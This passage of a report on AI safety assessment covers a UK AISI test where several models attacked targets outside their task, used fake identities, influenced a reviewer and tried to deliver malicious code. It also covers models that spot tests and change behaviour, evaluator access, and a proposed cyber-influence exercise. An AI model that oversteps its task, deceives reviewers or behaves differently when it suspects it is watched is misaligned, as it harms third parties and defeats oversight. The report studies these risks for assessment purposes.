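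The institute then built a larger test to see whether the July attack was an isolated case. It gave eight models cyber challenges in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a specified target, and recorded whether they attacked anyone else. Attacks typically had five stages, beginning with investigating an outsider and ending with delivering malicious code. The stages in between included creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer, so this is one of the few published tests that records both hacking and deception in the same attack.

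Six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once, according to Järviniemi and colleagues:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
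| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Under 10% |

A low score did not always reflect restraint. When they held back, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mainly cited the impracticality of an attack, while Opus 5 and some of the other models mainly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 might therefore attack more often if the attack were easier.

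The test cannot show whether the deception would have worked on a person, because another AI model simulated the reviewer. NATO's SYNESIS exercise has a similar weakness because its public is also simulated. Researchers could show the models' messages to human volunteers afterwards and ask whether they would approve the code. This would measure persuasion without exposing any real project.

### Models that recognise a test

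The last column of the table makes GPT-6 Astra's result hard to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models in tests the institute ran before its release. But a model that has identified its environment as simulated may attack more readily than it would on a live network. The attacks still broke the limits of Astra's task, so assessors cannot ignore them.

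Recognising that a test is about good behaviour can have the opposite effect, because the model may hold back. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when researchers asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models recognised the purpose much more often and attacked much less.

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence for training from its investigation of the four other incidents, where adding more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues said they could not confidently attribute the improvement to either cause. Their caution seems right for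 this test, since the models that behaved best were also among the most likely to know what it was for.

For more than a year, developers have reported such awareness in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model had voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of one set of transcripts. Anthropic notes that its card for Mythos 5 contains evidence that models do not put all of their thinking into words. Counts of voiced suspicion may therefore be too low.

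Removing obvious labels such as "EXERCISE" would not be enough to prevent this. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an AI agent in a closed test environment and found that, despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. It can be just as dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, as the July incident showed, so the technical barriers around a test have to work whether the model treats its situation as a test or as real.

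### What outside assessors may see and publish

Independent assessors depend on companies for access to unreleased models and internal records. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff work at Anthropic using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

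Those removals can be extensive. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The EU could do the same for its restricted exercise reports, which currently don't show outsiders how much has been withheld.

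OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo's team of six has four months to examine whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

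Transluce's work is the most relevant of these to influence risks, but it concerns deception by the model itself. A model that never lies to its users could still help one of them run a propaganda campaign. None of the announced pilots appears to bring together specialists in influence operations and specialists in cyber attacks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers access similar to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent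 Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo could say this because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

For the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic used a more graduated arrangement, in which a few researchers from each organisation could study the complete transcripts and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. The two organisations then compared findings but published their own conclusions. UK AISI is also giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

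## A worked design for a joint AI assessment exercise

CMX and PACE test how people respond to a crisis. The planners invent the adversary and decide what it does, so they learn about the officials who respond. Most AI assessments measure a model instead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, is typical. It lists automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that compare people with and without access to it. None of these methods checks whether the assessors would overlook something.

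A joint exercise could do either job, but it would need a different design for each:

- A **model test** would ask whether a model helps attackers link a cyber attack to an influence operation, for example by using a stolen document to make a forgery more convincing.
- An **assessor test** would ask whether cyber and influence specialists who each see half of a model's work recognise that their findings belong together.

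A model test has to keep the people and the setting as similar as possible, and an assessor test has to keep the model's behaviour the same, so that any difference in the results comes from whichever is being tested. If the model and the people both varied at once, nobody could tell which had caused the difference.

Existing exercises either measure AI systems or test the people who would respond to an incident. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* measured AI agents, while CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* rehearsed how companies and governments would work together on an AI security incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the American research organisation RAND in which participants advised the US president on a huge cyber attack that turned out to be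 the work of uncontrolled AI agents. The agents existed only in the scenario, so the exercise showed what the participants wanted to know and do, not what a real model could do.

### What others have proposed

The design below is original and untried, although others have published parts of the idea. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) wants NATO to hold more exercises that combine damage to infrastructure with AI-enabled attacks on public communication. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) proposes a tabletop exercise on AI-enabled manipulation that would assess the quality of participants' decisions, whether their confidence matched the evidence, and whether their response was proportionate.

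Both proposals would test responders. Nobody appears to have published a design for measuring how much a model helps attackers combine cyber attacks and influence operations.

### Agreeing the aims and the lead

Suppose a government institute has early access to a new AI model, and the developer must decide whether the model's safeguards are strong enough for release. The institute sets its exercise in the fictional port. A cyber team and an influence team play the attackers, and a neutral directing staff from a third organisation runs the exercise.

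The organisers first agree on what counts as a successful attack. In this example, the attackers succeed if they reduce the simulated public's trust in the port authority by a fixed amount within two days. Either team could do this alone, one by disrupting the port and the other by spreading false stories, so the organisers can compare separate attacks with joint ones. They choose the measure and the scenario together because, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a research workshop, scenario-building and statistical estimation are often done separately, and researchers end up measuring whatever they have data for.

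As in PACE, one team leads and supplies the main storyline. The influence team should lead the first exercise. Cyber tests are easier to automate, so an exercise led by the cyber team could easily become an ordinary cyber test with a few social media posts added. The teams can swap roles in the next exercise.

Nobody who will play in the exercise should help write the storyline. The Council of the European Union strongly recommended this separation for PACE17. The evaluators should also be independent of the directing staff, who may find it hard to admit that a scenario they spent months building did not work. NATO's exercise manual makes the director of evaluation independent of the exercise director, although the two coordinate their work.

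Finally, the organisers record the model's exact version and settings and keep them fixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this because a developer's update during a study can change the results.

### Building a closed setting

The cyber half of the setting is a simulated copy of the port authority's office network. The influence half is a simulated social media platform like the one that *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested with up to 100,000 AI agents. On that platform, simulated civilians see posts in their feeds, and fixed rules determine whether a post changes their views. *IO Factory* runs each campaign once with the influence operators and once without them, and treats the difference as the campaign's effect.

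The directing staff then connects the two halves, so that players can post to the platform a file stolen from the network, and a rumour on the platform can reach the simulated port staff. Without these connections, even a very capable model would have no way to link the two halves, and the result would be falsely reassuring.

Neither half is connected to the internet. After the July 2026 incident, relying on instructions alone to keep a model inside a test would be reckless.

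### Running each team alone and freezing the results

The cyber team spends a day trying to disrupt the port authority, and the influence team separately spends a day trying to turn the public against it. As in PACE17, the separate results will still be useful if the joint phase goes badly.

The directing staff resets the setting after every attempt. This precaution comes from a RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which one AI model saved time by building on the progress that a different model had left on the target system.

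The staff then freezes the results and writes them up as injects. In the cyber team's inject, the attackers might be able to read one employee's mailbox, have a draft memo about fuel deliveries, and have taken the booking system offline for six hours. In the influence team's inject, the public might doubt the port authority's announcements and one employee might trust a fake account. The injects leave out how each team achieved its results, so the influence specialists learn nothing about breaking into networks.

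The directing staff should freeze a poor result, a typical one and a strong one, and start some of the later attempts from each. If it hands over only the best result, the joint phase will show what happens after unusual luck.

### Continuing separately and together

From each frozen starting point, the directing staff runs the next two days in three ways, each with and without the model. The cyber team continues alone, the influence team continues alone, or both teams exchange their injects and work together. Runs with and without the model must begin from the same starting point, because otherwise the model would get credit for a better start as well as for what it did afterwards.

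A small group of defenders plays the port authority live. They can restore systems, warn staff and expose forgeries, but they do not know whether the attackers have the model. Sperisen and colleagues recommend active defenders because AI agents can now solve many tests in which the target does nothing to stop them.

Observers sit with the teams and record a link each time one team uses something the other obtained. They need this record because a model that writes well could make both teams more successful even if neither used the other's work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale AI risks, similarly distinguishes between harm that spreads from one system to another and harm in several systems that has a common cause. In the port exercise, a forged memo that copies the wording of the stolen draft would count as a link, but two unrelated successes on the same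 afternoon would not.

Afterwards, each team writes its own judgement of the model before reading the other's. The evaluators then help them write a joint report that records any remaining disagreements. For each recommendation, the report names someone to carry it out and sets a deadline, which the PACE17 instructions did not require.

### Measuring what the model adds

Suppose the teams make 20 attempts of each kind, with these invented results:

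| Who continues from the frozen results | Successes without the model | Successes with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber team alone | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Influence team alone | 3 of 20 (15%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Both teams together | 5 of 20 (25%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The model raises the joint success rate by 45 percentage points, but only part of this comes from linking the two kinds of attack. The model would also help two teams working side by side with no contact, and only one of them would have to succeed. If their chances are independent, at least one would succeed in about 19% of attempts without the model (1 − 0.95 × 0.85) and just over 40% with it (1 − 0.85 × 0.70), an increase of about 21 points. The other 24 points are the estimate of what the model adds when the teams work together.

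A joint attack could have an unremarkable success rate and still involve something neither team had seen before. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that placed four kinds of hazard in the environments of agents running on 16 models. Tested one at a time, the hazards reduced the agents' success rate by a total of 67.3 points. Together they reduced it by only 38.2 points, probably because they often spoiled the same tasks. Yet 18.9% of the kinds of failure in the combined tests had not appeared in any of the matching single-hazard tests. The experiment did not concern influence operations, but it suggests that assessors should record new methods as well as scores.

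### Why one attempt is not enough

If the true joint success rates were 25% without the model and 70% with it, comparing one attempt with the model to one without it would often mislead. The attackers would succeed with the model and fail without it only 52.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.75). In another 40% of cases both attempts would succeed or both would fail, and in the remaining 7.5% the model would appear to make the attackers worse.

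Twenty attempts of each kind would be enough to show that the model helps the joint team, because the margin of error on the 45-point increase is about 28 points either way. But the 24-point estimate combines all six success rates in the table and has a margin of about 38 points, so the true figure could be zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 24-point effect, the institute would need a little over 100 attempts of each kind, or more than 600 in total.

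This would be very hard to do with human teams. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for UK AISI in which 157 people attempted cyber attacks, half of them with AI tools. Most of the differences in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams. A joint exercise would also need specialists in two fields, who are much harder to recruit.

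Counting participants can also make a study look larger than it is. Teammates share what they learn, so 12 teams of five provide 12 independent results, not 60. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore advises researchers to consider such sharing when deciding whether to assign individuals or whole groups to use AI.

AI agents make repetition much cheaper. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the 157-person trial to newer models working as agents. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although the human participants had almost never completed the harder ones. The institute could therefore use agents in place of both teams for hundreds of attempts and reserve human teams for a few dozen, to check whether people use the model in ways that the agents do not.

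An agent cannot make an attempt without a model, so the agent runs need an older, publicly available model for comparison. They then measure how much the new model adds to what attackers already have, which may be more useful for a decision about release than a comparison with no model. The joint report should also give the date of the tests, because the 157-person trial ended in January 2026 and newer models had overtaken its main result by April.

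### Testing whether the assessors would notice

The assessor test uses recordings from the model test, so it does not need a live model. The directing staff gives one half of the recorded material to the cyber specialists and the other half to the influence specialists, then watches whether the two teams put the halves together. Every pair of teams can receive identical material, and there is no risk that a model will recognise the test or escape from it.

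A simple calculation shows why the speed of sharing matters. Each team sees one new warning sign a day for four days, and a team raises the alarm once it knows of five signs. The table counts the signs known to each team at the end of each day:

| Day | No sharing | Immediate sharing | Sharing after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6, **alarm** | 3 + 1 = 4 |
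| 4 | 4, no alarm | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6, **alarm** |

Without sharing, neither team raises the alarm. With immediate sharing, the alarm comes on day 3, and with a two-day delay, it comes on day 4.

A shorter delay does not always help. If reports took one day to arrive, each team would know of five signs on day 3 (3 + 2), so the alarm would come as early as with immediate sharing. A three-day delay would still produce an alarm on day 4 (4 + 1), but a four-day delay would produce none before the campaign ended. An institute that moves reports by hand across an air gap could use this kind of calculation to decide whether a faster transfer is worthwhile.

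The calculation assumes that every sign is genuine and equally important, and that no two signs describe the same event. It also assumes that each team recognises its signs, passes on all of them after the same delay, and uses the same threshold. Most of these assumptions would not hold with real assessors. For example, the cyber team might not think a stolen draft memo was worth reporting, or both teams might report the same fake account, so that it is counted twice.

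The assumption that every sign is genuine matters most. Each team could raise the alarm on day 3 without sharing if it lowered its threshold from five signs to three. That would cause more false alarms, but so would sharing. If each team saw three innocent signs during a quiet week, neither would react alone, but together they would have six and raise the alarm.

The exercise therefore needs some storylines in which the signs are unrelated, and the evaluators have to count false alarms as well as missed campaigns. Sharing information is better than lowering the threshold for raising an alarm only if it helps people see connections, such as a sentence from the stolen draft appearing in the forged memo.

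Scala's framework offers a better rule than counting to five. Analysts group accounts, messages and events into an "information manipulation set" when they provisionally judge that these belong to the same operation. They then rate separately how confident they are in that judgement and how much harm the operation could do. Low confidence and severe potential harm might justify urgent monitoring but not a public accusation. In an exercise, the evaluators know which events belong together, so they can check the players' judgements. The framework covers influence operations, so the cyber specialists would have to add their own kinds of evidence.

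RAND's exercise shows that such a test can be short. Each session took two hours, had 10 to 16 participants and required no preparation, so Smith and colleagues could run the same scenario four times with different people. They made small changes between sessions to sharpen the discussion. This suited an exercise meant to collect ideas, but in an assessor test it would make the sessions harder to compare. The institute should keep the material fixed and randomly assign pairs of teams to share immediately, after two days, or not at all.

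### Exercise labels and models that recognise tests

The directing staff would have to remove the "EXERCISE" label from everything the model reads, but a fictional port with a neatly unfolding crisis may still look like a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In each company's family of models, the newest one scored highest. This is a problem for the agent runs in the port exercise, which compare a new model with an older one, because part of any difference might come from the new model being better at recognising the test.

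The institute can measure the problem before the exercise by mixing records from a trial run with records of real use and asking the model which are which. Li and colleagues found that a model's writing style can affect the answers, so the real-use records should come from the same family of models. They recommend publishing the model's scores on this test alongside safety results. Their method assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

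It is less clear how the institute should respond to a high score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence. One study found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, but an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In another experiment, researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A developer could try this on its own model, but most outside assessors lack the necessary access.

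No known method reliably prevents the model from recognizing a test, so the best remaining option is to limit what the report concludes. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that produces a restricted claim about a model instead of a capability score. For the port exercise, the claim might be that the model helped the teams link their attacks in a setting it could probably identify as a test. If the model did not help them, the institute should not conclude that it would be equally unhelpful to real attackers.

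### Scripts and simulated participants

Scripted injects cannot reveal a method their writers did not think of, so the injects in the port exercise set only the starting point. The attackers and defenders can then act freely. The observers should also record everything the model does that the planners did not expect.

This is only a partial remedy because the setting, like a script, limits what the attackers can do. If the simulated platform has no private messages, the attackers cannot use them to win over a port employee, even if the model could have written persuasive ones. Specialists from outside the planning team could look for such gaps before the exercise, but nobody knows how to build a setting that allows for every possible method.

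The simulated public has a similar limitation. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Showing some of the posts to human volunteers would test individual messages, but not a whole population's reaction to a campaign lasting several weeks.

Simulated officials cause a different problem because they reply too quickly. At the NATO–Ukraine exercise in Bydgoszcz, some participants joined from their home countries and had difficulty coordinating across time zones, according to FDD. Yvonne Rötter, the German officer who commented on the contest, said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". A directing staff that answered for all those ministries would have hidden both difficulties.

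The simplest remedy is to invite the real decision-makers for a few hours. In the port exercise, they would include the person at the company who can delay a release and the duty officer at the national cyber agency. If some cannot attend, the directing staff could send their offices a harmless request through the normal channel some weeks earlier, time the reply, and build that delay into the exercise. An office might respond faster in an emergency, so the recorded time is only a rough guide.

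Some missing participants may hold evidence the assessors do not know exists. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) warned in a white paper that each group involved sees only fragments of how attackers use AI in cyber attacks. The organisers could ask AI companies, victims and investigators to review the scenario, but there is no complete list of whom to ask.

### Secrecy and repetition

If the joint report is as secret as the EU's reports on PACE, other institutes will repeat the same mistakes. The port exercise would make the lessons easier to publish, because its injects already separate what the attackers achieved from how they did it. Within a few weeks, the institute could publish the design, the number of attempts, the success rates and the false alarms, and keep the methods in a restricted annex. Smith and colleagues published their main findings and their scenario after only four sessions.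 The details of a dangerous new method would have to stay secret at least until defenders could protect themselves, and there is no known way to share such details widely without also helping attackers.

The parts of the exercise that need only AI agents are the easiest to repeat, and two-hour sessions with assessors are manageable. The parts that need senior officials and company executives are the hardest. NATO holds CMX every two years or so, and a chief executive is unlikely to attend 20 versions of the same fictional crisis. There is no known remedy for this, but the institute can ask several executives to make the same decision once each, using identical evidence. It should treat their answers as examples of what might happen, not as a measurement.
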